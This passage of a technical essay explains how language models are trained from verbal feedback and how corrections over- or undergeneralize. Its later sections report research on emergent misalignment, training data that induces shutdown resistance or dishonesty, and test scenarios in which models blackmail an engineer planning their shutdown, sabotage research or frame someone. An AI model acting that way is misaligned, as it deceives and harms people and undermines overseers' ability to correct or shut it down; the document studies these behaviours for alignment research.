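Let $\pi^-$ be the original model's distribution and $\pi^+$ the distribution of the revised answers. If $y$ and $y'$ are a pair with one answer from each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y$ is the revision:

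$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)\,\pi^-(y' \mid x)}{\pi^+(y \mid x)\,\pi^-(y' \mid x) + \pi^+(y' \mid x)\,\pi^-(y \mid x)}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the first product turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}.$$

An answer gets a high reward if the feedback made it much more probable. We can now put this reward into the exact solution on which DPO is based, with the original model as the reference. The optimal policy is

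$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^-(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and with the feedback these become 0.2 and 0.8. The second answer has become four times as probable and the first a quarter as probable. For $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, so the second answer gets $0.2 \times 4^2 = 3.2$ and the first $0.8 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.05$. After division by their total, the second answer has a probability of about 0.98. The results for three values of $\beta$ are:

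| $\beta$ | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy copies the revised answers, as in context distillation. A larger $\beta$ leaves it between the original model's distribution and that of the revised answers. A smaller $\beta$ makes it go further than the revisions did and avoid answers typical of the original model. This can be useful because a revision sometimes fails to follow the feedback.

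Stephan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the exponent 10 and the exaggeration extreme. Suppose the feedback raises the probability of a good answer from 20 to 60 per cent, a factor of 3, and that of an endless list of questions from 0.01 to 0.2 per cent, a factor of 20. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy would write the endless list 0.2 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would write the list nearly always, because $20^{10}$ is so much larger than $3^{10}$ that it outweighs the list's low initial probability.

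The researchers trained for only one pass over the data, which presumably stops far short of this optimum. Still, exaggeration could explain some of what happened with DPO alone. In the insurance example, its answer repeated almost the same question many times, each time asking how the chatbot handles a different matter. C3PO used the same pairs and the same $\beta$, but it also trained on thousands of words of ordinary text, which may have kept its answers coherent. That might also be why C3PO had a higher in-scope score than DPO alone, even though its extra terms apply only to out-of-scope prompts. In line with this, lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 reduced adherence and increased overgeneralization.

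The derivation assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent, whereas the model writes each revision with the original answer in its prompt and normally keeps much of it. Stephan and colleagues confirmed the formula in a simulation with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs, but the two answers in each simulated pair were also independent.

### Several corrections at once

People usually have more than one correction. With C3PO, each correction can have its own LoRA adapter, and a developer can add the adapters together without retraining. Stephan and colleagues tried this with ten pairs of instructions. The combined models followed both instructions about as well as models that had learned only one, with no increase in changes outside the scope.

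The result suggests a way to avoid the forgetting that may have occurred when ILF training ran in successive rounds. But the experiment tested only two adapters, and side effects that are acceptable for one correction can add up. If each correction changed 5 per cent of unrelated answers, independently of the others, 20 corrections would change 64 per cent of them. The experiment also didn't test instructions that contradict each other.

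The researchers also tried a stricter way to preserve the model's behaviour on out-of-scope prompts. They trained the adapter to match the original model's full probability distribution at every token, rather than training it on the original model's answers. This substantially lowered adherence on in-scope prompts, and the researchers suggest that learning the correction may require small changes outside its scope.

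That explanation is plausible but not certain. As in context distillation, the two constraints would differ only in noise if the answers were exact samples from the original model. They were not, because the sampling settings favoured the most probable tokens. The difference could come from the noise, the sampling settings, or the strength of the new constraint relative to the DPO term.

### How well do the results support the claims?

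In the abstract, Stephan and colleagues claim that C3PO reduces overgeneralization by 30 per cent while following feedback about as well as prompting does. Neither claim matches their table well. Overgeneralization falls from 0.503 to 0.150, which is 35 points or 70 per cent, so the abstract understates the reduction. It also overstates how well C3PO follows feedback, because the in-scope score falls from 0.677 to 0.563, or 17 per cent, and the margins given for these scores are only about 0.03. The abstract published at ICML also gives the figure of 30 per cent.

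A greater concern is that the test prompts were similar to the training prompts. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both sets, and the researchers split them at random within each category, so the test prompts were new but of the same kinds as the training prompts. A user might write near-scope prompts in categories that GPT-4 didn't think of, and C3PO has no examples of those. Testing only on familiar categories favours the methods that trained on near-scope prompts over prompting, which needed no examples.

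The test prompts were also easier than many real cases. GPT-4 was told to write in-scope prompts that were clearly within the situation and near-scope prompts that were clearly outside it, and an ambiguous case, such as an email to both the boss and the user's sister, would fit neither description. The feedback always stated the situation it applied to, so the study doesn't show how C3PO would handle feedback like "this summary misses the point", where the model would have to infer the scope.

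GPT-4 also determined the scope, so the tests can't reveal any mistakes it made about scope. For example, it might treat a chat message to the boss as near-scope because the correction about emojis mentions only emails. C3PO would then train the model to keep using emojis in such messages, and this would count as a success in the tests, although many users would disagree.

GPT-4 was the judge for 86 of the 100 instructions, and the researchers report no comparison of its verdicts with people's. Its errors could distort $S_{\text{out}}$ in either direction. It might rate two answers equal because it classed the instruction as irrelevant to the prompt, and a change would then go uncounted. But two answers from an unchanged model also differ by chance, and the absolute value counts every such difference as a change, so some of C3PO's 0.150 may be noise. The researchers don't report a comparison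 of the original model with itself, which would have shown how much.

The scores also don't measure the quality of the answers. One of C3PO's answers in the brochure example introduces a list of health programmes but ends before naming any. It still counts as following the feedback because the format is right. Stephan and colleagues include a prompt for judging which of two answers is more helpful, but report no results from it.

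The researchers chose the training settings using 10 of the 50 instructions they wrote themselves, and those 10 seem to be among the 100 in the results. That may have helped C3PO a little, but a tenth of the data can't account for its lead over the other methods. A more serious limitation is that they tested only one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has 7 billion weights and was small even in 2024. It had trouble deciding when an instruction in the prompt applied, which may have made prompting look worse than it would with a stronger model.

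### Do newer models still overgeneralize?

Evidence on newer models comes from research on assistants that store users' preferences and add them to the prompt. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 39 formal writing tasks, such as a letter to a tax official. Ten invented users each had five stored preferences. Typically, one or two of the five were appropriate for the task, such as bold formatting, and the rest were not, such as jokes or the nickname "Rambo". Three annotators had to agree on whether each preference was appropriate.

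The misapplication rate is the percentage of inappropriate preferences that a model applied. It ranged from 38 per cent for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, a later version of the model trained with C3PO, to 86 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mistral also applied only half of the appropriate preferences, so its low rate is not evidence that it distinguished well between the two kinds. In general, models that applied more of the appropriate preferences also applied more of the inappropriate ones.

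Yoon and colleagues then told four of the models to use only the preferences that suited the task. The arrows show how the percentages changed.

| Model | Inappropriate preferences applied | Appropriate preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 → 12.8 | 88.7 → 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 → 40.7 | 87.6 → 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 → 14.0 | 87.9 → 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 → 21.5 | 87.3 → 86.6 |

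For Gemini and Claude, one added instruction removed most of the overgeneralization with little downside. Reasoning lowered both scores for the older Mistral model, but it made two newer models apply more preferences, both appropriate and inappropriate, when the instruction was absent. With the instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B applied fewer inappropriate preferences and more appropriate ones than the version without reasoning.

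These percentages aren't comparable with Stephan and colleagues' scores. The stored preferences had no stated scope, so the models had to infer from social convention that a tax official doesn't want jokes, which is harder than noticing that an email isn't addressed to Jared. But the benchmark left out cases on which the annotators disagreed. Its judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with human annotators on 89 per cent of 300 answers, which is better evidence of reliability than the C3PO study offers.

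Preferences for emojis and nicknames were among those that models most often applied in the wrong place. Yoon and colleagues suggest that models treat such surface features as simple commands about wording. They also think current training rewards models for following preferences without teaching them when not to, and they recommend adding examples in which a preference should not be applied.

Other work suggests that similar problems occur in longer conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested 30 combinations of models and memory systems for irrelevant, sycophantic or repetitive use of stored information about a user. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26 to 61 per cent, and filters applied afterwards helped only slightly.

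Near-scope examples can also teach a model to handle rules that remain in its prompt. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses pairs of training examples in which a rule either does or doesn't apply. In one example, the model must count the letter "a" in a sentence that contains six. The worked examples in the prompt all add 1 to the true count, but a note says they illustrate a design not yet in use, so the model has to answer 6, not 7. The note's wording varies so that the model can't rely on one phrase to recognise that the rule is irrelevant.

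There seems to be no published replication of the C3PO results, and no test of the method on a model from 2025 or 2026. *More Than a Score* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, still lists training on synthetic preferences with limits on unrelated changes among existing methods. But overgeneralization gets little attention as a training problem. The overview table in the survey by Tayal and colleagues lists information loss and filtering quality as the challenges of training on verbal feedback, and does not mention overgeneralization.

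Recent work that changes a model's weights usually checks for side effects with a general benchmark. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), for example, trains models on medical and safety prompts, then uses IFEval to measure how well they follow unrelated instructions. Such a test can show that a model has become worse overall, but it would probably not detect that a model has stopped using emojis in emails to the user's sister, because very few of the test's questions would involve emojis.

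Research on model editing comes closer. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes the field's standard tests, which measure whether an edit works, whether it extends to other inputs within its scope, and whether answers to unrelated inputs stay the same. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) applies such tests to models that process both images and text, and finds a trade-off like the one in the C3PO study. Several methods that leave the original weights unchanged preserve unrelated answers but often fail to apply an edit to other versions of the same question. However, these edits mostly concern facts, which have a more definite scope than preferences about tone or format.

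## When does a correction fail to reach the cases it should cover?

Suppose a developer trains a model on the emoji correction, and the model then puts a smiley in an email to Dana, whom the user has just described as their boss. The model has undergeneralized, and there are three possible causes:

- The model didn't apply the correction reliably even with the correction in its prompt, so some of the training examples were already wrong.
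- The examples were right but too similar to each other. They might all have contained the words "my boss", for instance.
- The examples contained all the necessary information, but the weights hold it in a form that works only for requests like those in training.

A developer can check for the first cause by putting the correction back in the prompt. If the smiley still appears, the problem began before training. The other two causes are harder to tell apart, because more varied examples can help with both.

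### Failure to use feedback in the prompt

ILF, context distillation and self-distillation all depend on a model responding correctly to the feedback it reads, which it may not do. When GPT-3 rewrote summaries for ILF, more than four in ten of the selected refinements missed the annotator's main point. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would do better with nearly ideal feedback, using three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They did not train the models, so the results concern only this first cause of failure.

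The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, trivia, exam questions, graduate-level science and two kinds of multiplication. For each question, the procedure was:

1. The model answers the question. If the answer is right, the procedure stops.
2. If it is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the question, all attempts so far, the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It explains which step was wrong or how to reach the right answer, without revealing that answer. A filter masks the answer if it appears in the feedback anyway.
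3. The model tries again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

Jiang and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with that of an ideal model that makes full use of the feedback. This target is below 100 per cent where the feedback was faulty. Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 per cent below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA, the science test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

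Llama 4 Maverick did better with more detailed feedback, reaching 73.3 per cent on AIME and 96.5 per cent on GPQA, compared with 46.6 and 85.9 per cent when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The 85.9 per cent is surprisingly low, because GPQA questions have four options and a model that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt. On about one question in seven, Maverick must have kept repeating rejected options or failed to give a valid answer. Jiang and colleagues saw models repeat rejected options on other multiple-choice tests too, often staying with one or two.

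To find out why questions remained unsolved, the researchers had o4-mini, another OpenAI model, classify the failures of the two Claude versions on four tasks. Depending on the version and task, it attributed 63 to 100 per cent of the failures to Claude not following good feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of the classifications they checked. But some of the percentages probably come from very few questions. On GPQA, the split for Claude with extended thinking was 85.7 to 14.3 per cent, which would fit a total of seven questions.

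The feedback was also less helpful than it could have been, because its author knew the answer but had to conceal it. In one example of "resistance", Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and chose wheat. The feedback was to review the historical timeline and find the crop that really started the change. Scout chose wheat again. It should have tried another option, but the feedback included no fact that indicated which one.

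Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations for the failures:

- Overconfidence: the probability a model gave to its first answer didn't predict whether it would improve.
- Familiarity: on trivia questions, accuracy showed no consistent relation to how often people viewed the Wikipedia pages of the people or things involved.
- Complexity: the number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little to do with it.
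- Particular questions: different models got stuck on different ones.

Sampling more varied answers hardly helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The cause is unknown and may vary from case to case. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20 per cent when it had to treat the numbers as hexadecimal (base 16). A model that can't do a calculation reliably will fail at it even if it has learned all the advice.

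Newer models can still fail to follow a plain instruction, as Gemini 3 Flash occasionally did when Don-Yehiya and colleagues told it how to fix an error. Their test was easier than Jiang and colleagues' because the feedback could reveal the solution. Tayal and colleagues also note that a model may receive an accurate error message from a program and still misidentify the cause. If the model then writes its own training examples, they will teach the wrong fix.

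### Training examples that are too similar

Suppose the model follows the emoji correction perfectly when it is in the prompt. The developer collects a few corrected emails, all in response to prompts such as "Write an email to my boss asking for Friday off" and "Write an email to my boss asking for a week off in May". At least three rules fit these examples equally well but give different results for new prompts. The table shows whether each rule would keep emojis out of the email.

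| Rule | "Write an email to my boss about the budget" | "Dana is my boss. Ask her for Monday off" | "Dana is my boss. Write to her about the budget" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emojis if the prompt says "email to my boss" | Yes | No | No |
| No emojis in requests for time off | No | Yes | No |
| No emojis in emails to the user's boss | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The training loss is the same for all three rules. A neural network may rely partly on each of these features, since it doesn't usually learn one clean rule, and then the correction has less effect on prompts that lack some of them. Near-scope examples don't necessarily solve the problem, because an ordinary email to the user's sister, with emojis, is consistent with every rule in the table. It helps to vary the in-scope examples by using other names for the boss, other subjects and other ways of asking. In C3PO, this variety depends on GPT-4,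 which writes the prompts.

In the extreme case, the only training example is the correction itself. Akyürek, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *DUNE* with 951 "edits", sentences that state something a model should take into account. About 40 per cent were recent events, such as the first successful transplant of a pig's heart into a human patient in January 2022, or calculations, such as "54 * 76 = 4104". The rest were scientific principles or explanations of why a stereotype is wrong. The model had to use the edit to answer the test questions. For the calculation, it had to work out what a shop owner pays for 76 dozen T-shirts at 54 dollars per dozen.

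The researchers fine-tuned each model on all the edits at once, then asked the questions without the edits in the prompt. They also tested the original models with the relevant edit in the prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy for two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion weights).

| Model and subject | Before | After fine-tuning on the edits | With the edit in the prompt |
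|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, recent events | 39.9 | 38.6 | 90.2 |
| Llama-2, arithmetic | 43.0 | 43.0 | 82.3 |
| Llama-2, science | 55.6 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| Flan-T5, recent events | 37.4 | 32.2 | 98.5 |
| Flan-T5, arithmetic | 8.6 | 11.6 | 95.5 |
| Flan-T5, science | 79.8 | 78.2 | 85.6 |

Fine-tuning on the sentences achieved almost nothing, although both models could use most of them when they were in the prompt. The figures don't show whether the models had failed to learn the sentences or had learned them but couldn't apply them. Either way, a developer can't expect a model to follow a correction just because it was in the training data. ILF, context distillation and C3PO avoid this failure because they train on answers that apply the correction.

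The edits about stereotypes show that the first stage can increase the bias it is meant to reduce. One set of questions was about people in ambiguous situations, such as which of two job candidates with young children would be less committed to work. Putting the relevant edit in the prompt reduced biased answers from 50.5 to 19.4 per cent for Google's chatbot Bard, but increased them from 61.1 to 78.6 per cent for Flan-T5-XXL. The edits had to describe each stereotype in order to reject it, and perhaps the description influenced the weaker model more than the rejection did. Context distillation with such a teacher would make the student more biased.

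DUNE is closer to verbal correction than most research on editing, because its edits are ordinary sentences. But Akyürek and colleagues left out preferences such as "Refrain from using boilerplate language", because DUNE's questions have single correct answers and checking whether a model follows a preference needs a subtler test.

### Do the consequences of a changed fact change too?

A model can learn a new fact and still answer as if its consequences were false. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, using methods that change one fact directly in the weights. These methods take a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Prince, sibling, Nicholas Carminowe", rather than a correction in words.

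After an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas, several other answers should change. Prince should now be Nicholas's sibling, and Nicholas should be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Questions about "Prince Roger Nelson" should get the same list of siblings as questions about "Prince". Other answers should not change. Prince's mother should stay the same, and Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.

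Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, meaning those after which the model gave the new answer to the direct question. They used only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, after edits by three methods.

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
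| Logical consequences (Nicholas's sibling) | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Facts that lead to the edited subject (siblings of the label's founder) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Unaffected facts about the subject (Prince's mother) | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row measures overgeneralization. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edits, and its answers should have stayed the same, but the edits made more than 60 per cent of them wrong. The same edits also failed to change some answers they should have changed, so a developer can't assume that a correction with side effects has reached every case it should cover.

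Average accuracy over the six kinds of test was between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and editing method. Accuracy on alternative names was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. Larger models did better. Logical consequences were harder to get right for well-known subjects. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME's accuracy on these consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. A change to a popular subject affects more related facts, which may explain the difference.

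Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, it beat ROME, a method that changes the weights, by 29 points on average. When either approach failed, the model usually declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer instead of keeping its old one. This happened in at least 68 per cent of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined.

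*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that accuracy after an edit generally falls as a question requires more reasoning steps, and identifies two-step questions as the hardest of Cohen and colleagues' categories. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical consequences as the hardest. The GPT-2 results suggest that the hardest category depends on the editing method, since MEND did worst on two-step questions and ROME on logical consequences. *UniEdit* (2025) provides 311,000 edits, each with one test of whether the edit extends to a related question and another of whether it leaves the answer to an unrelated question unchanged.

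### Why fine-tuning can miss a simple inference

Direct edits change a few weights in an unusual way, so their failures might not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found similar failures there. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or as training data, and asked the same multiple-choice questions afterwards. They used four main sets of facts:

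- Fictional celebrities. Training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the facts in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had come last in other training sentences.
- A hundred comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Fine-tuning again did worse, but by less.
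- Sixty-nine pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and the prompt did much better still.
- A hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects with invented names, described in 2,200 short articles. The prompt was better overall, though fine-tuning did lead to some correct reversals. Other facts in the articles may have pointed to the same answers.

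The SFT loss explains why reversals are a problem. Let $n$ be the celebrity's name and $d$ the description. Training on sentences with the name first raises $\log \pi_\theta(d \mid n)$, but the test depends on $\pi_\theta(n \mid d)$. Although both orders state the same fact, they are different strings of tokens, and the loss for one does not constrain the probability of the other. When the original sentence is in the prompt, the model can work out the reversal while it processes the question.

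Lampinen and colleagues therefore had a language model work out the consequences before training. In one version, it rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. In the other, it had all the documents in its prompt and wrote down what followed from combining one of them with the rest. Adding these texts to the training data raised accuracy on every set of facts. On the celebrities, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the model with the facts in its prompt, and on the hierarchy it often did better. The added texts only stated what the originals already implied, in more of the forms that might be needed to answer a question.

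Training on separate sentences instead of whole articles increased the benefit. The researchers suggest that when an earlier sentence in an article has already stated a fact, the model can easily predict the rephrased version and so learns little from it.

For some categories in the hierarchy, the training data gave only the parent category, as if a text said only that dogs are mammals. The model had to infer everything else about these categories, and having the documents in the prompt helped very little. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 8 billion weights, did worse on some inferences with the documents in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning. Adding the inferences to the training data helped this smaller model too.

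### From facts to habits

None of these studies trained a model on a correction like the emoji sentence. Jiang and colleagues used critiques without training, Akyürek and colleagues trained on sentences that stated events, calculations and principles or rejected stereotypes, and the other two studies taught models facts. Reversals matter less for the emoji correction, because the model has to work out how to write a given kind of email and seldom has to identify the kind of email from how it is written. Two-step inferences matter more, because to leave emojis out of Dana's email, the model must combine "Dana is my boss" with what it has learned about emails to the boss. The first fact is in the prompt, which should make this easier than answering questions for which both facts are only in the weights.

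A preliminary experiment by Lampinen and colleagues tested something closer to learning a habit. They invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, in which "sin" becomes "meep" and $b^x$ becomes $x^b$. Training included products of some pairs of expression types, and the test used products of other pairs. The model did about as well on the new pairs as on new examples of the familiar ones. If corrections behave like this, a model that has learned to leave emojis out of emails to the boss and to write emails about budgets should be able to write the boss an email about the budget without emojis. The experiment did not test types of expression that were missing from training altogether.

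With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding remarks to the training data helped less reliably than adding inferences had for facts. Eight training examples worked better when each answer began with a remark that correctly named the types of expression involved. The same remarks didn't help when they came after the answer, and remarks written by a language model didn't help even when they came before it. The benefit may have come from the model identifying the problem before it answered. For the emoji correction, the equivalent would be training the model to note that Dana is the boss before it starts the email.

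## What decides how far a correction spreads?

A few corrected emails to a boss can teach a model a rule that is too narrow or too broad. If the emails are both fairly formal and free of emojis, the model might learn "no emojis" or "be formal". The table shows how a model following each rule would respond to different prompts.

| Prompt | "No emojis in emails to my boss" | "No emojis" | "Be formal" |
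|---|---|---|---|
| "Write an email to my boss asking for Friday off" | No emojis | No emojis | No emojis |
| "Write an email to my sister asking if she is free on Friday" | Casual, with emojis | Casual, without emojis | Formal, without emojis |
| "Which emoji suits a birthday card?" | Suggests one | Suggests none | Suggests one in formal language |
| "Tell my son a story about a dragon" | Playful | Playful | Stiff |

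The training data contain only prompts like the first, so the loss doesn't distinguish between the rules. Researchers call this underspecification. Training still changes how the model responds to the other prompts.

How a correction spreads depends partly on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about a model specification, which describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values if their documents had discussed different specifications.

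### Why similar prompts change together

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, analyse a simplified language model that helps to explain how a correction spreads. The model represents each text by a fixed list of numbers, the hidden state $\phi$. A single matrix $W$ turns every hidden state into scores for the possible next tokens, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training changes only $W$. One gradient step on a text with hidden state $\phi$ changes the matrix by

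$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, \phi^{\top},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For another text with hidden state $\phi'$, the scores then change by

$$\Delta W \phi' = -\eta\, g\,(\phi \cdot \phi').$$

If all hidden states have length 1, the product $\phi \cdot \phi'$ is 1 for identical states and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the product is 0.9 for the emails to the boss and the sister, and 0.1 for the email to the boss and a question about tides (these numbers are invented). A step that lowers a smiley's score by 1 in the email to the boss then lowers it by 0.9 in the email to the sister, but only by 0.1 in the answer about tides.

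Lowering the score for the boss without changing it for the sister takes a change to the matrix at least $1/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 2.3, times as large as the smallest change that lowers the boss's score by the same amount but may also change the sister's. If the training data has no email to the sister, the smaller change is enough, and it makes emojis less likely in both emails. This is only a rough picture, because a real network's hidden states also change during training.

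### Narrow examples with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues trained on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. With this framing, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

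The code was the same in both cases, so it can't have caused the effect by itself. Insecure code in response to an ordinary request fits the rule "write insecure code", but it also fits the broader rule "harm the user". In a security course, a helpful assistant would write the same code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also reports new experiments, in which narrow fine-tuning led to a broad misalignment rate of 27.7 per cent. The paper attributes this to something like a bad character that the model already contains and the training brings out. Before fine-tuning, four unrelated kinds of harmful data shared a small set of directions in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been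 fine-tuned raised it as high as 45.4 per cent.

The same group's later study of "weird generalization" (also 2025) found broad effects from harmless data. After training on outdated names for birds, a model began to respond as if it were living in the 19th century. The names fit the rule "use old names for birds", but a person of that period would also have written them.

In both studies, the models learned from examples, not from corrections in words. But ILF and C3PO also turn a correction into example answers before training, so models trained with them could learn unintended lessons in the same way.

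Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for more datasets of this kind. They wanted sets of about 150 prompts and answers that looked like ordinary training data but produced one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In one of their four search methods, a language model wrote descriptions of possible datasets, the researchers trained a small model on data generated from each, and the language model made small changes to the more successful descriptions for the next round.

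The search produced 6,575 datasets. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a resulting behaviour in 63 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86 per cent. Reading the training data is therefore a poor way for a person to predict how far its effects will spread.

The number of datasets doesn't show how common such side effects are, because Ye and colleagues went looking for them. Some of the effects may also be small, since a dataset counted if at least three answers showed the behaviour and the rate was above the confidence interval for the original model. But side effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

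It is unclear how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

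How far a correction spreads is at least partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varied from question to question, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. When the activations for training and test prompts overlapped more, fine-tuning tended to shift them in more similar ways. This fits the simplified model, in which a correction spreads to texts with similar hidden states.

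### Rules and reasons

Anthropic applies a similar idea to rules in its 2026 constitution for Claude, claiming that training even a narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. A model that learns to follow this rule might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act on that conclusion in other situations. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and cites no study for it.

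An explanation might prevent the wrong lesson by ruling out some of the rules that fit the examples. If the user adds that their boss finds emojis unprofessional, the rule "no emojis" becomes a less plausible reading of the corrected emails, because that reason doesn't apply to the sister.

The most direct test of training on reasons is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It uses fictional scenarios in which a model can achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. For a second version of this dataset, they prompted the assistant to discuss its values, then removed that instruction before training, as in context distillation. In a third dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and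 the assistant gave advice based on the constitution, without facing such a scenario itself.

The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misalignment rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3 |
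| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | about 1 |
| Advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19 |

The advice dataset was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of scenarios and far less similar to the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the tests is riskier, because it can reduce misbehaviour in the tests without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

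These results don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The added instruction also told the model to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, so the answers may have differed in attitude as well as explanation. The rewriting step also improved the advice, but the researchers describe the improvement only as quality. The number of examples doesn't explain the results, since repeating some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 conversations per dataset gave similar rates. A stronger test would remove the reasons from the best answers and leave everything else unchanged.

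In *Teaching Claude Why*, a companion page, Anthropic says it had hypothesised the benefit of teaching principles when it discussed the constitution. Li and colleagues provide further support, since training on documents about a specification substantially reduced the same kind of misbehaviour. They believe that demonstrations alone teach a model patterns but not the principles behind them. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* calls this the researchers' theory.

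Results from outside Anthropic are more mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of adding explanations to the training data for language tasks. Only one consistently did better than training on the correct answers alone, and it worked best when the correct answers kept a large weight in the loss.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that training reward models on the right verdicts alone made their reasons 7.08 per cent less consistent with people's reasons in an unfamiliar domain. Training on reasons as well raised consistency there by 1.4 per cent instead, but it raised consistency in the familiar domain by 12.13 per cent, so most of the benefit did not carry over to the unfamiliar one.

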